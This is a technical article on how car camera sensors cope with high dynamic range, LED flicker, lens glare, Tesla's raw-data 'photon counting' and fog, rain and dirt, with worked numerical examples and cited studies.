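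Each pixel can contain a large and a small photodiode that collect light at the same time. If the small one is a tenth as sensitive as the large one and holds as many electrons, it saturates at ten times the brightness. Lalanne and colleagues estimate that the small photodiode takes at least 5% of the light from the large one, so the camera performs slightly worse in the dark.

A larger drawback is the drop in signal-to-noise ratio where the two signals join. When the large photodiode fills up at 10,000 electrons, its ratio is 100, but the small one has collected only 1,000 electrons, so its ratio is at most 32. Objects just bright enough to saturate the large photodiode therefore look noisier than slightly darker ones. Making the small photodiode a hundred times less sensitive than the large one would extend the range by another 20 dB, but it would then have only 100 electrons at the join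 and a ratio of 10.

When a photodiode is full, further electrons normally drain away. Some sensors instead let them spill into an overflow capacitor inside the pixel, which can hold many times as many electrons as the photodiode. The sensor reads the two separately and combines the results. This needs only one exposure, and it avoids a sudden drop in the number of electrons collected at the brightness where one reading takes over from the other. But the capacitor takes up room in a pixel that makers are trying to shrink, and its reading is noisier than the photodiode's.

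The extra noise comes partly from the order of the measurements. To read the photodiode, the circuit measures the empty storage node, moves the charge in, measures again and subtracts the first value. This removes the random error left over from emptying the node. The capacitor starts filling during the exposure, so the circuit has to measure its empty level afterwards, and the error doesn't cancel.

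Heat makes this worse. Electrons leak into the pixel's storage even in darkness, and the leakage grows exponentially with temperature. It also varies from pixel to pixel, leaving a fixed pattern that averaging several frames can't remove. Oh and colleagues found that above 80 °C this pattern limited image quality where the readings join. Changes to the manufacturing process reduced the pattern about 28-fold. Oh and colleagues also showed that a clock's white panel looked grainy when the signal-to-noise ratio at the join was 10. Their sensor keeps that ratio above about 18 at 100 °C.

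### A Samsung sensor in numbers

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor*, describe a Samsung design that combines the last three methods. Its large photodiode is ten times as sensitive as the small one, and a capacitor stores the small one's overflow. This is the sensor behind the read noise and sensitivity used in the low-light examples. With the same f/1.8 lens and 11-millisecond exposure, its three charge stores fill at these luminances:

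| Charge store | Capacity (electrons) | Luminance that fills it (cd/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Large photodiode | 10,000 | 130 |
| Small photodiode | 10,000 | 1,300 |
| Overflow capacitor | 210,000 | 27,000 |

On its own, the large photodiode would saturate on a road under an overcast sky. With all three stores, the camera can record the tunnel scene in one exposure. The pedestrian's coat yields about 12 electrons in the large photodiode, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.4 per pixel, so the pedestrian is visible but noisy. The sunlit road yields about 25,000 electrons in the small photodiode and its capacitor, and the white van about 195,000, just below saturation. The oncoming headlamp, at 50,000 cd/m², would still saturate the sensor. In Yoo and colleagues' test photograph from inside a tunnel, objects on both sides of the exit are clearly visible.

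The range formula for this sensor is

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(sensitivity ratio × capacitor capacity / noise)

The formula includes the sensitivity ratio because light that produces 210,000 electrons in the small photodiode would have produced 2.1 million in the large one. With the read noise of 0.83 electrons, the formula gives 20 × log₁₀(10 × 210,000 / 0.83), or about 128 dB. The reported range is 120 dB with the chip at 85 °C, which corresponds to a noise of about 2.1 electrons.

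Much of the gap between 128 dB and 120 dB comes from photon shot noise. Yoo and colleagues define the darkest level as the one where the signal equals its total noise. With a read noise of 0.83 electrons, shot noise raises that level to about 1.5 electrons, which reduces the range to 123 dB. Heat probably accounts for most of the other 3 dB. The 128 dB figure describes the circuit without shot noise, so 120 dB is closer to what a warm camera can use.

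The joins are also noisier in the heat. At 105 °C, the lowest signal-to-noise ratio above the dark end of the range is about 18, so noise makes brightness vary by roughly 6% from pixel to pixel. At that brightness, a coat that differs from its background by only 5% would be hard to make out in a single pixel, although averaging many pixels would reveal it.

### Why 150 decibels may not beat 120

Some makers quote much higher numbers. Sony (2025) announced the IMX828, an 8-megapixel car sensor with a maximum dynamic range of 150 dB. *2.1µm LFM Automotive Pixel with Single Photodiode* (Innocent, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 150 dB from an onsemi test chip.

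| Sensor | One exposure | Highest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics, Lalanne and colleagues | 116 dB | 116 dB | Largest bright signal over the noise of the dark reading |
| onsemi, Oh and colleagues | 97 dB | 120 dB | Second exposure of 0.13 ms |
| Samsung, Yoo and colleagues | 120 dB | 120 dB | Total noise at 85 °C |
| onsemi, Innocent and colleagues | 126 dB | 150 dB | Second exposure |
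| Sony IMX828 | Not stated | 150 dB | 120 dB with flicker mitigation on |

The higher figures often depend on a second exposure, which brings back ghosting, or on a mode that gives up another feature. The Sony sensor loses 30 dB, a factor of 32, when it suppresses LED flicker. The 120 dB it reaches with suppression on may be the more relevant figure for a car that has to read traffic lights.

Dynamic range figures also depend on temperature and on how noise is defined. The title of a 2020 paper claims 132 dB in a single exposure, but Yoo and colleagues list that sensor at 121 dB in a table comparing it with their own, counting total noise at 85 °C. The same table lists a 2021 sensor at 110 dB in one exposure, although its paper's title claims 150 dB. Both titles may be correct, but comparing them directly would tell a buyer little about which camera sees better when leaving a hot tunnel.

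A complete camera's dynamic range can also differ from its sensor's. *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement* (Plutino, Bagnati and Rizzi, 2024) found that the range a camera captures depends on its lens and on how bright and dark areas are arranged in the scene. Suppose stray light from a bright area adds 100 electrons to every pixel in a dark corner, where a coat gives 4 electrons and the wall behind it 2. The coat's pixels then have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10, which looks good, but the noise is about 10 electrons, five times the 2-electron difference between coat and wall.

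The IEEE 2020 standard for car cameras deals with this by testing whether the camera can tell two patches apart. The standard's default test, according to Image Engineering's *IEEE 2020*, measures the contrast-to-noise ratio between the patches, one of which is twice as bright as the other. Stray light lowers this score rather than raises it. Image Engineering sells equipment for such tests, so it has an interest in the method, but the reasoning is sound. Testing the finished camera while hot, with its own lens and windscreen, would show more about how it performs on the road than any number on a sensor's data sheet.

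### Traffic lights that look dark

Many LED lamps switch on and off faster than people can see, and the length of each pulse controls how bright they look. A camera with a short exposure can take a picture between two pulses and record a lit lamp as dark.

In one test by Oh and colleagues, a tail light and a speed-limit sign flashed 100 times a second, lighting for 1 millisecond and then going dark for 9. A 0.13-millisecond exposure that starts at a random moment overlaps a pulse about 11% of the time. But if a lamp pulses 90 times a second and the camera takes exactly 30 frames a second, every frame falls at the same point in the pulse cycle. A red light could then look dark for many frames in a row, until the timing of the lamp or camera drifts.

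An exposure longer than the time from one pulse to the next always catches some light, as Oh and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. An 11-millisecond exposure is therefore long enough for any lamp that pulses at least 91 times a second. The recorded brightness can still vary, because an 11-millisecond exposure of the 100-hertz lamp may catch one full pulse or nearly two. The lamp then seems to flicker but never goes out completely.

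An exposure long enough to catch the lamp's pulse can saturate the sensor. An 11-millisecond exposure collects 110 times as much light as a daylight exposure of 0.1 milliseconds, so the sensor needs an extra 41 dB at the bright end. The Samsung sensor therefore needs its small photodiode and capacitor by day. Laser Focus World's *Seeing is believing with today’s CMOS image sensor technology* (2024), by an executive of the sensor maker OmniVision, also describes how a short exposure can miss the pulse, while a long one catches it but saturates. A saturated lamp also loses its colour, because the red, green and blue pixels all reach their maximum. Sony says its IMX828 records luminances up to 47,000 cd/m² before saturating, which helps it keep red signals and tail lights red in daylight.

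Adding a very short second exposure extends the dynamic range but reintroduces flicker for the brightest lamps. In the simulation by Oh and colleagues, the recorded brightness fluctuated much more once the 0.13-millisecond exposure contributed, with variation larger than the average signal. The lamp remained detectable because the long exposure still captured it.

A long exposure also blurs moving objects, so no single exposure suits both a traffic light and a cyclist. Mobileye developed a method in which one camera takes two wide-range images within each frame, one with longer exposures and one with shorter ones. The software can take the traffic light from one image and the cyclist from the other, though it has to combine results from slightly different moments. The camera can send one of the images at reduced resolution to save data. Mobileye claims that, under optimal conditions, the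 method gives up to about five times less motion blur at night and an image up to twice as good in low light. Sony worked with Mobileye to build the method into the IMX828.

### Squeezing the range into eight bits

Even if the sensor captures the whole scene, the neural network may not receive all of it. Many detectors take 8-bit images, which have 256 levels per colour. If the processor spaced those levels evenly and put the white van at the top, the coat in the tunnel would be at level 0.002 and would round to zero, along with the wall behind it.

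Tone mapping avoids this by giving dark areas more of the levels. If it spread 120 dB over 256 levels in equal ratios, each level would be about 5.6% brighter than the one below. A pedestrian 3% darker than the background could then end up on the same level and vanish. In the darkest areas, noise would have hidden such a small difference anyway, but on a sunlit road the sensor can distinguish differences of about 1%, so the conversion discards detail that the camera recorded. Processors can also adjust each part of the picture separately, which preserves more local contrast but changes how bright different areas look relative to one another.

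Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward RAW Object Detection*, tested how much this matters. They collected about 25,000 driving images from a Sony car sensor, by day and by night, and combined four 12-bit readings into each 24-bit raw image. A linear 24-bit scale can represent a range of 144 dB. They then trained the same small detector on different versions of the images:

| Version of the image | Average precision, day | Average precision, night |
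|---|---|---|
| 8-bit picture from a car image processor | 52.1% | 50.3% |
| 24-bit raw, no tone adjustment | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| 24-bit raw, fixed brightness curve | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| 24-bit raw, adjustment learned with the detector | 58.7% | 54.2% |

Raw data alone made the results far worse. Most pixel values in a wide-range image are close to zero, with a few very large ones from lamps and sky, and the network had trouble learning from such numbers. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues with daytime images, nearly all the benefit of the usual processing came from the tone adjustment. Removing only that step lowered the score from 53.3% to 35.2%, while using it alone gave 51.7%.

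The table also suggests that how the processor distributes brightness levels matters more than whether there are only 256 of them. Raw data with a fixed curve scored the same as the 8-bit picture by day and only half a point higher at night. When a small network chose the curve for each image and adjusted bright and dark pixels separately, the score was 6.6 points higher than with the 8-bit picture by day and 3.9 higher at night. *RAWDet-7* (2026) reports similar evidence that detectors trained on raw images reduced to a few bits, with suitable scaling, performed about as well as those trained on ordinary pictures and sometimes better.

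The collapse to 1.7% at night is not inevitable. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* used the public part of the same collection and a detector pretrained on other images, and almost unprocessed raw data scored 54.5% at night. The paper's own adjustment raised the night score to 59.7% and the daytime score from 36.1% to 38.0%. Two large networks designed to produce attractive pictures scored only 15.9% and 11.9% at night. Results can also depend on the camera. In *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025), minimally processed raw data matched ordinary pictures with a Sony camera but scored more than 11 points below them with a Nikon.

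Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. The *Task-Aware* adjustment has about 3,000 learned values and processes an 8-megapixel image in 26 milliseconds, a third of the time Xu and colleagues' method needs. At 30 frames a second, that still uses most of the 33 milliseconds between frames before the detector starts. The study trained on desktop graphics cards, and a car's computer may be faster or slower.

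Another approach is to keep the exposures separate instead of merging them into one picture. Onzon, Bömer and colleagues passed each exposure through the early layers of a network, which then selected the exposure with the most useful information for each part of the image. At a tunnel exit, the network relied on the shortest exposure for the road outside and the longer ones for the interior. Average precision on difficult driving scenes was 2.7 points higher than with conventional merging. The sensor captured the same light in both cases, so conventional processing was discarding information the detector could use.

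A wider dynamic range doesn't always produce a better average score, however. Liu, Shah and Wandell simulated a sensor with a large and a small photodiode in each pixel across 2,000 driving scenes and compared it with the large photodiode alone. Detection of cars stayed at 39%, and detection of people rose only from 22.4% to 24.4%, which they did not consider significant. But the small photodiode clearly helped in individual scenes, where it kept detail at a tunnel exit and revealed a motorcyclist hidden by headlamp glare. Most frames contain no pedestrian in such a spot, so an average over thousands of frames barely reflects the few in which braking depends on dynamic range.

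### Event cameras and single-photon cameras

Two unconventional sensors avoid the usual trade-off between exposure and saturation. One is the event camera, which does not capture frames. Each pixel stores the last brightness it reported and sends a signal, called an event, when the light has risen or fallen from that level by a set percentage, often between 10% and 50%. Each event records the pixel's position, the time to within microseconds and whether the light increased or decreased.

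Event-camera pixels respond to percentage changes in brightness, so a 20% change produces the same event in a tunnel as in full sun. Specifications commonly list a dynamic range of 120 dB or more. That figure is the range of lighting in which the pixels can still detect changes, so it isn't equivalent to the dynamic range of a sensor that measures brightness. In very dim light, shot noise triggers false events and the pixels react more slowly.

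The same principle limits the camera in traffic. When the car waits at a crossing, a pedestrian who stands still produces almost no events. A lamp that pulses 100 times a second produces a continuous stream of them, and rain adds more. An event camera can't easily read the colour of a signal or the text on a sign, so a car would still need ordinary cameras. Xu and colleagues note that pairing the two adds hardware cost and computing work, and that their views never line up perfectly. Most detectors are also designed for frames, and most training datasets consist of them.

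A single-photon camera counts individual photons. Each pixel contains a photodiode held at such a high voltage that one photon can trigger an avalanche of electrons large enough for a simple circuit to detect. This nearly eliminates read noise but, as in the headlamp example, reducing read noise helps much only in scenes too dark for normal driving.

After each avalanche, the pixel needs time to recover. If recovery takes 100 nanoseconds, the pixel can count at most 110,000 photons in 11 milliseconds, which gives a range of about 101 dB with one photon as the darkest level. The count gradually levels off near the maximum, so software can extend the range by estimating higher brightnesses from the count or from the gaps between photons.

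Heat again reduces this range, because thermal energy also sets off avalanches and the circuit counts them as photons. At 1,000 false counts a second, an 11-millisecond exposure contains an average of 11, with a random variation of about 3.3. The simple counting range then falls to about 89 dB. Each pixel also needs its own counting circuit, which makes it hard to match the size and resolution of ordinary car sensors. Every avalanche uses power, so a bright scene heats the chip further. For now, a conventional sensor with two photodiodes and an overflow capacitor offers car makers a wide range at 8 megapixels, in frames that existing software can use.

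## Glare: stray light in the lens

Glare can mean two different faults in an image. The first is saturation, where a bright source overloads the pixels that face it. The second is stray light, where light scatters or reflects inside the lens or windscreen and lands on pixels that face something darker. Either can hide a pedestrian beside an oncoming headlamp. A wider dynamic range largely prevents saturation but only partly helps against stray light, because the affected pixels still record the pedestrian's light and the lamp's as a single sum.

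### How light goes astray

Dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter light. This produces a haze around a lamp and sometimes long streaks, whose directions depend on the shape of the aperture. A greasy or worn windscreen scatters even more light.

Light also reflects between the surfaces of the lens. The first reflection sends a ray back towards the road, so it must reflect again to reach the sensor. Liu and colleagues, who built the ISETHDR simulation at Stanford University and Ford, note that modern coated surfaces typically reflect less than 1% of the light. Each pair of surfaces therefore sends less than 1% of 1%, or one part in 10,000, to the wrong place. But a lens with six separate elements has 12 surfaces, which make 66 pairs that can each add stray light.

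Lens makers reduce stray light with anti-reflective coatings, hoods and internal baffles. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a paper on spacecraft cameras, describes a small lander on Japan's Hayabusa2 asteroid mission whose camera had L-shaped baffles and a coating inside its housing. A hood can block a light source just outside the camera's view, but not one within it, such as an oncoming headlamp or a low sun.

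### One headlamp and one pedestrian

Headlamps often exceed 6,000 cd/m², according to Liu and colleagues. Stray light at one part in 10,000 of that would be 0.6 cd/m². A pedestrian's coat that receives 3 lux and reflects 10% of it has a luminance of about 0.1 cd/m², so the stray light could be about six times as bright as the coat.

This is an upper bound for one pair of surfaces, because it assumes that the reflection is as sharp as the lamp's image. Most reflections are out of focus, and one that is ten times as wide as the lamp's image is a hundred times dimmer, at 0.006 cd/m². But some lamps are much brighter than 6,000 cd/m², and other pairs of surfaces and scattering add to the total.

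The table shows how much stray light affects the camera's view of the pedestrian from the low-light examples, who is 100 m away with 3 lux on the coat and a background four-fifths as bright as the coat. The last column is the contrast-to-noise ratio between coat and background, which should be about five or more for reliable detection.

| Stray light (cd/m²) | Electrons added per pixel | Ratio over 280 pixels |
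|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.006 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.06 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 380 | 0.9 |

The last row corresponds to a headlamp of 50,000 cd/m², like the one in the dynamic range example. All of these levels are far too low to fill a pixel, so a sensor with more dynamic range would give the same result.

Software can use neighbouring pixels to estimate the stray light and subtract it, but it can't subtract the shot noise that light adds. At 0.6 cd/m², the extra 46 electrons vary by about 7 from one frame to the next, while the coat and its background differ by only 1.5 electrons. Tripling the exposure to 33 milliseconds would raise the ratio from 2.4 to about 4.1 but increase motion blur.

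Similarly, *LUCID* (2026), a study of night photography, reports that lens coatings don't fully remove flare when the contrast is extreme, and that intense flare can completely hide the scene behind it. Flare-removal software then needs a generative model to infer the missing content. This may improve a photograph, but a car can't rely on inferred content to detect whether a person is really there.

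### A rider who appears and then vanishes

Testing a sensor against realistic flare requires the true brightness of every lamp. Finished photographs lose this information because they clip headlamps to plain white, so adding flare to them gives only a rough imitation. Liu and colleagues instead used physical light levels to model 2,000 scenes on country roads, with vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and deer. They rendered each scene four times, lit separately by the sky, the headlamps, the streetlights and the remaining lamps. Because light from separate sources adds up, a weighted sum of the four versions can turn a scene from day to night without rendering it again.

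The simulated light then passes through a model lens. The lens spreads each point of light into a small pattern, the point spread function:

point spread function = |F(a × e^(iφ))|²

Here F is the Fourier transform, φ describes the lens's focusing errors, and a describes how much light passes through each part of the aperture, including the effects of the aperture's shape, dust and scratches. The program applies the pattern to the whole scene, one wavelength at a time, so a lamp that is twice as bright produces twice as much flare. A sensor model then adds noise and saturation. The simulation omits reflections between lens surfaces, so it probably understates the flare of a complex lens.

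To check the model, Liu and colleagues photographed a night road with a Google Pixel 4a phone, lengthening the exposure from 5 to 40 milliseconds, and simulated the same phone in a similar scene. The flare and the saturated areas spread to a very similar extent in the photographs and the simulations. They compared the images by eye, and the real scene had a cyclist where the simulated one had a motorcyclist, so the comparison supports the general size of the effect more than its exact value.

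Both riders had headlamps behind them. The riders became easier to see as the exposure rose from 5 milliseconds, but at 40 milliseconds the flare had grown and masked a significant part of each. A longer exposure saturates fainter parts of the haze, even though the proportion of stray light stays the same. If the haze weakens with the square of the distance from the lamp, an exposure eight times as long makes the saturated patch about 2.8 times as wide.

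The two-photodiode sensor in the same study revealed the motorcyclist because its small photodiode, 100 times less sensitive than the large one, recorded differences in brightness where flare had saturated the large one. The combined image also showed a deer at the dark roadside, which the large photodiode had captured. However, the small photodiode's reading still included the lamp's stray light and the shot noise from that light.

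Liu and colleagues warn that flare from other vehicles' headlamps may also cause a car's automatic high beams to switch on or off wrongly.

### Driving towards a low sun

Sunlight scattered in the lens and windscreen lays a veil over the picture. If the veil is even, its brightness is roughly

veil luminance = scattered share × illuminance at the lens / solid angle of the view

If a low sun delivers 50,000 lux to the lens and the glass scatters 1% of it across a view of 120 by 67 degrees (about 2 steradians), the scattered light adds a veil of 250 cd/m² to the image. In shade that receives 5,000 lux, a dark coat has a luminance of about 80 cd/m² and the asphalt behind it 160. The veil raises these to 330 and 410, so the coat goes from half as bright as the road to about four-fifths as bright. If a dirty windscreen scatters 10%, the luminances become 2,580 and 2,660, and the coat is only 3%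 darker than the road.

A good sensor can still measure that difference. In 11 milliseconds, the small photodiode and overflow capacitor of the Samsung sensor described earlier would collect about 19,800 electrons from the coat and 20,400 from the road. Leaving circuit noise aside, the contrast-to-noise ratio is about 3 in a single pixel, and pooling pixels makes it much higher. The difference can therefore remain measurable under a heavy veil by day, but at night a much fainter veil can hide a pedestrian from whom only a few photons reach the camera. This calculation assumes a uniform veil. Real scattering is strongest close to the sun, so someone standing almost in line with it is harder to see than the calculation implies, and the pixels there may be full.

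### Detectors and driving models in glare

How glare affects a car's driving depends heavily on where it falls in the image. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and text into a driving plan. It added artificial glare to 688 driving scenes, either over a hazard or elsewhere.

| Condition | Collision rate | Plans within 2 m of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
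| Clear image | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| Glare at level 3, elsewhere | 15.7% | 10.6% |
| Glare at level 3, over the hazard | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Glare at level 5, over the hazard | 20.9% | 18.5% |
| Glare at level 5, over the hazard, sudden | 16.6% | 14.4% |

Repeating the clear test changed both figures by only 0.1 points, so the increases are unlikely to be chance. Glare elsewhere in the image did no measurable harm, so a test that places glare at random would understate the problem. Sudden glare did less damage than lasting glare, perhaps because the model still had clear earlier frames of the hazard. More worryingly, the model didn't slow down when glare reduced visibility. Under lasting glare at level 5, its plans covered about 5% more ground in five seconds than with a clear image.

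Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the American standards institute, tested how far away five detectors could recognise a stop sign, mostly in simulation (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). Fog and a low sun harmed detection most. A low sun also dims the scene, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stray light. The detectors were also trained on general photographs, not driving scenes. The researchers compare recognition distance with the distance a car needs to stop, which roughly doubles on wet asphalt in their example.

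Low sun after rain is thus a bad combination, and the wet road adds its own glare. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how sunlight reflected from a wet surface can hide lane markings completely. This light comes from the road itself, so a cleaner or better coated lens wouldn't remove it.

Flashing lights can make detection intermittent. *PaniCar* (2025) found that a detector's confidence in an object rose and fell with the flashing lights of an emergency vehicle, mainly in the dark. When confidence falls below the detection threshold, the detector stops reporting an object that it had detected a moment before.

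### Tesla's "direct photon count"

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked how a camera-only car copes with sun glare, which he understood to blind the camera. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that glare does not blind it. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, he credited "direct photon counting", which bypasses the image signal processor, and said that a car can then drive "pretty much straight at the sun".

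Conventional car sensors don't count single photons, so by "photon counting" Musk probably means that the neural network receives raw sensor values instead of a processed image. A Tesla patent application supports that reading. King of Computer Media's *Musk shares Tesla FSD “photon counting reconstruction” technology* (2026) describes how the car's computer splits each 16-bit raw value into two 8-bit parts, processes them separately and merges the results, because its chips work best with 8-bit numbers.

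The idea was several years old by then. 42how's *kill the isp teslas pure vision pathway makes a critical leap* (2022) reported that Musk had described it in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Basenor's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points*, a vendor's blog post, dates the first public version to January 2022, when Tesla gave its network for static objects 10-bit sensor values instead of 8-bit pictures. The network's recall (the share of real objects that it finds) reportedly improved by 3.9%, and its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) by 1.7%. These figures cover driving in general, so they don't show how much the change helps in glare.

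Tesla has published no test of the method in glare, so what it can and can't fix has to be inferred from how sensors work. An image processor can turn bright areas white even when the pixels that recorded them aren't full. If it shows everything above 5,000 cd/m² as white, a pale lorry at 10,000 cd/m² disappears against haze at 15,000, but a sensor that records up to 27,000 still has both values. Raw values could also help when stray light veils the image, because tone mapping can erase a difference as small as the 3% that the dirty windscreen leaves between the coat and the road.

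Musk is therefore partly right about processing. *An FPGA-Based Visual Processing System for Autonomous Driving under Extreme Lighting* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a less drastic way to achieve the same goal. It cuts the image processor from more than ten hardware modules to five, and corrects exposure and local bloom around lamps on the raw values, before the processor fills in the missing colours. That order makes sense because filling in colours mixes neighbouring pixels and can spread the effect of a saturated one.

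A full pixel shows only that the light reached at least a certain level, so no network can recover the true brightness from it. Raw values also do not separate stray light from light that belongs to the scene. In the night example with 0.6 cd/m² of stray light, a pixel on the coat holds about 53 electrons, of which 46 come from the headlamp and cannot be distinguished from the others. Bypassing the processor does not change the lens, the windscreen or the capacity of the pixel.

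In May 2026 Musk posted two images of one scene, the first almost white with glare and the second with vehicles and other details visible. If both came from the same exposure, as King of Computer Media reports, many of the white areas can't have been saturated on the sensor, and the pair is fair evidence that an ordinary picture discards useful detail. The images don't show how often the car detects a pedestrian near the sun, and Musk supplied no test data with them. Even *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026), an enthusiastic Tesla North article, mentions owners of cars with the older Hardware 3 computer who still have trouble when the sun shines straight into the lens.

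Tesla has told the American regulator, NHTSA, more about the method than it has told the public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that it prepared a presentation on the method for NHTSA in July 2025, including data captured in low visibility, and asked the agency to keep the marked contents secret. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for a technical description, including how far the method reduces glare. The answer was due on 12 August, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

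A patent listed in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Tesla, Inc* covers a car that estimates visibility from its own camera images and adjusts its driving accordingly. Tesla applied for the patent in May 2023, more than a year after the company reportedly began using raw sensor values, so its engineers evidently still expected the cameras' view to be poor at times.

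## Fog, rain, snow and dirty lenses

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight into it. With distance the object gets fainter, while a pale veil in front of it gets brighter. In evenly lit fog,

light received = L × e^(−bd) + A × (1 − e^(−bd))

where L is the object's luminance from close up, A is the luminance of the fog where nothing else shows through, and d is the distance in metres. The extinction coefficient b describes how quickly the fog removes light with distance. The difference between the object and the fog behind it shrinks by the factor e^(−bd), and so does the contrast. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, traces this contrast law to Koschmieder in 1924.

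At the visibility distance V, 5% of the contrast remains, so e^(−bV) = 0.05 and b = ln 20 / V, or about 3 / V. The 5% threshold is a convention and doesn't mark the point where cameras can no longer detect objects. Koschmieder proposed 2%, and others have suggested values from 0.8% to 20%. Weather stations use a slightly different measure, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the two measures as roughly equivalent.

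The table gives the share of contrast that remains at three distances. A car needs about 26 m to stop on a dry road at 54 km/h, and 90 m at 108 km/h.

| Visibility distance | b (per metre) | Contrast at 26 m | Contrast at 50 m | Contrast at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.010 | 77% | 61% | 41% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 62% | 40% | 20% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 46% | 22% | 7% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 21% | 5% | 0.5% |
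| 25 m | 0.120 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

In fog with 100 m visibility, a car travelling at 54 km/h has to recognise a pedestrian at nearly half the usual contrast to stop in time, which is easy. At 108 km/h, only 7% of the usual contrast is left, or 2% if the road is wet and the car needs 128 m to stop. Better cameras help little because contrast falls exponentially with distance. A camera that needs half as much contrast would see only 23 m further in this fog.

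An object's visibility in fog also depends on what is behind it. Suppose the fog has a luminance of 3,000 cd/m², typical of an overcast day, and a pedestrian's dark coat has a luminance of 160 cd/m². At 90 m, most of the pedestrian is seen against the brighter fog further away, and the coat is still about 6% darker than its background. A white lane marking is seen against asphalt at the same distance, so the fog veils both equally. If the paint is four times as bright as the asphalt in clear air, it is only 2% brighter at 90 m, so a car's camera can fail to detect the lane marking while it still detects a person standing in the lane.

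### Stretching faint contrast

Software can subtract the light scattered by the fog and amplify what is left, but this amplifies the noise too. In daylight, the noise is low enough for the correction to work. With the Samsung sensor and 11-millisecond exposure from the earlier examples, a pixel that faces the fog collects about 23,000 electrons, with shot noise of about 150, or 0.7%. Restoring full contrast at 90 m means amplifying by a factor of 15, which raises the noise to about 10%, so the person would look grainy but clear.

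At 180 m the factor would be about 220, and the noise in each pixel would exceed the restored signal. Averaging over the pedestrian's 86 pixels would still give a contrast-to-noise ratio of about 4, just short of the roughly 5 needed for reliable detection. If photon noise were the only limit, a camera in daylight could therefore see nearly twice as far as the official visibility distance. A real camera will see less far because its pixels differ slightly in sensitivity and real fog is patchy.

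An 8-bit image can lose the contrast much earlier. If its 256 levels are evenly spaced, the full range from black to white at a distance of 90 m spans 17 levels when visibility is 100 m, and about one when visibility is 50 m.

### Headlamps in fog

At night the car has to supply the light, which crosses the fog on the way out and again on the way back. The fraction that gets through both ways is e^(−2bd), or 5% for a coat 50 m away when visibility is 100 m. In the earlier example, headlamps that put 3 lux on the coat in clear air gave 7.3 electrons per pixel, which this fog reduces to 0.36.

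The droplets also reflect the headlamps back at the camera. According to the WMO, most of the scattered daylight that reaches an observer comes from the fog close by. This should be even more true of headlamps, whose beam is brightest near the car. If droplets send a twentieth of the light they scatter, per steradian, straight back, a rough estimate is that the fog more than 20 m ahead alone adds about 0.06 cd/m², or 5 electrons per pixel, over ten times what the coat contributes.

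If the background is four-fifths as bright as the coat, the pooled contrast-to-noise ratio at 50 m is about 13 in clear air. In fog, the loss of light alone reduces it to 1.7, and backscatter reduces it further to 0.7. Doubling the power of the lamps would raise it only to about 1.0, because they light the fog as well as the coat. High beams perform worse than this estimate because they also light the fog at camera height, which is why fog lamps sit low and point down. An oncoming car remains visible from further away because the light from its lamps crosses the fog only once.

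### Rain, spray and falling snow

WMO advises more care in applying these visibility figures to rain and snow. Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets and much further apart, so moderate rain reduces the contrast of a distant scene less than fog does. Drops close to the camera appear as separate streaks. A drop 2 mm wide falls at about 6.5 m/s, so it moves about 7 cm during an 11-millisecond exposure. If it falls 2 m in front of a camera with 32 pixels per degree, it leaves a streak about 65 pixels long. By day the streak is faint, because the drop spends only about 3% of the exposure in front of any one pixel.

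Snowflakes fall more slowly than raindrops and reflect more light, so they show up as solid white blobs, especially in headlamp light. A flake 1 cm wide and 2 m away spans about 9 pixels, the same width as a pedestrian 100 m away. Software can tell the two apart by comparing frames, because the flake moves much farther across the image than the pedestrian does.

Spray behind a lorry acts like a short, dense bank of fog. If it is as thick as fog with 20 m visibility and extends 10 m behind the lorry, 22% of the contrast gets through, the same as through 50 m of the fog in the main example. When the lorry hits standing water, the spray can thicken within a second and leave the following car too little time to slow down.

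### Drops, ice, salt and mud on the glass

Dirt on the lens or windscreen blocks part of the view and leaves the rest clear. It is so close to the camera that it is far out of focus, and its effect depends on the size of the lens opening. A speck of mud 3 mm wide blocks about a ninth of the light entering the 9 mm opening of the windscreen camera described earlier, but can cover the whole opening of a small camera in a door mirror. A water drop also acts as a lens, and can replace a pedestrian in the image with a smeared patch of sky.

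A small patch of dirt on a lens can hide a cyclist approaching from a side road all the way to the junction. The car's movement soon brings most objects out from behind the dirt, but when two road users are on course to collide at steady speeds, each stays in the same direction as seen from the other until they meet.

Extra cameras protect against a dirty lens only if they don't all get dirty together. If each of three forward cameras were blocked 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be blocked together a millionth of the time. But one splash of slush from a lorry can cover the whole front of the car, and road salt dries into a film on every exposed lens during the same journey. Cameras behind the windscreen usually sit side by side, so ice on the glass can block them all.

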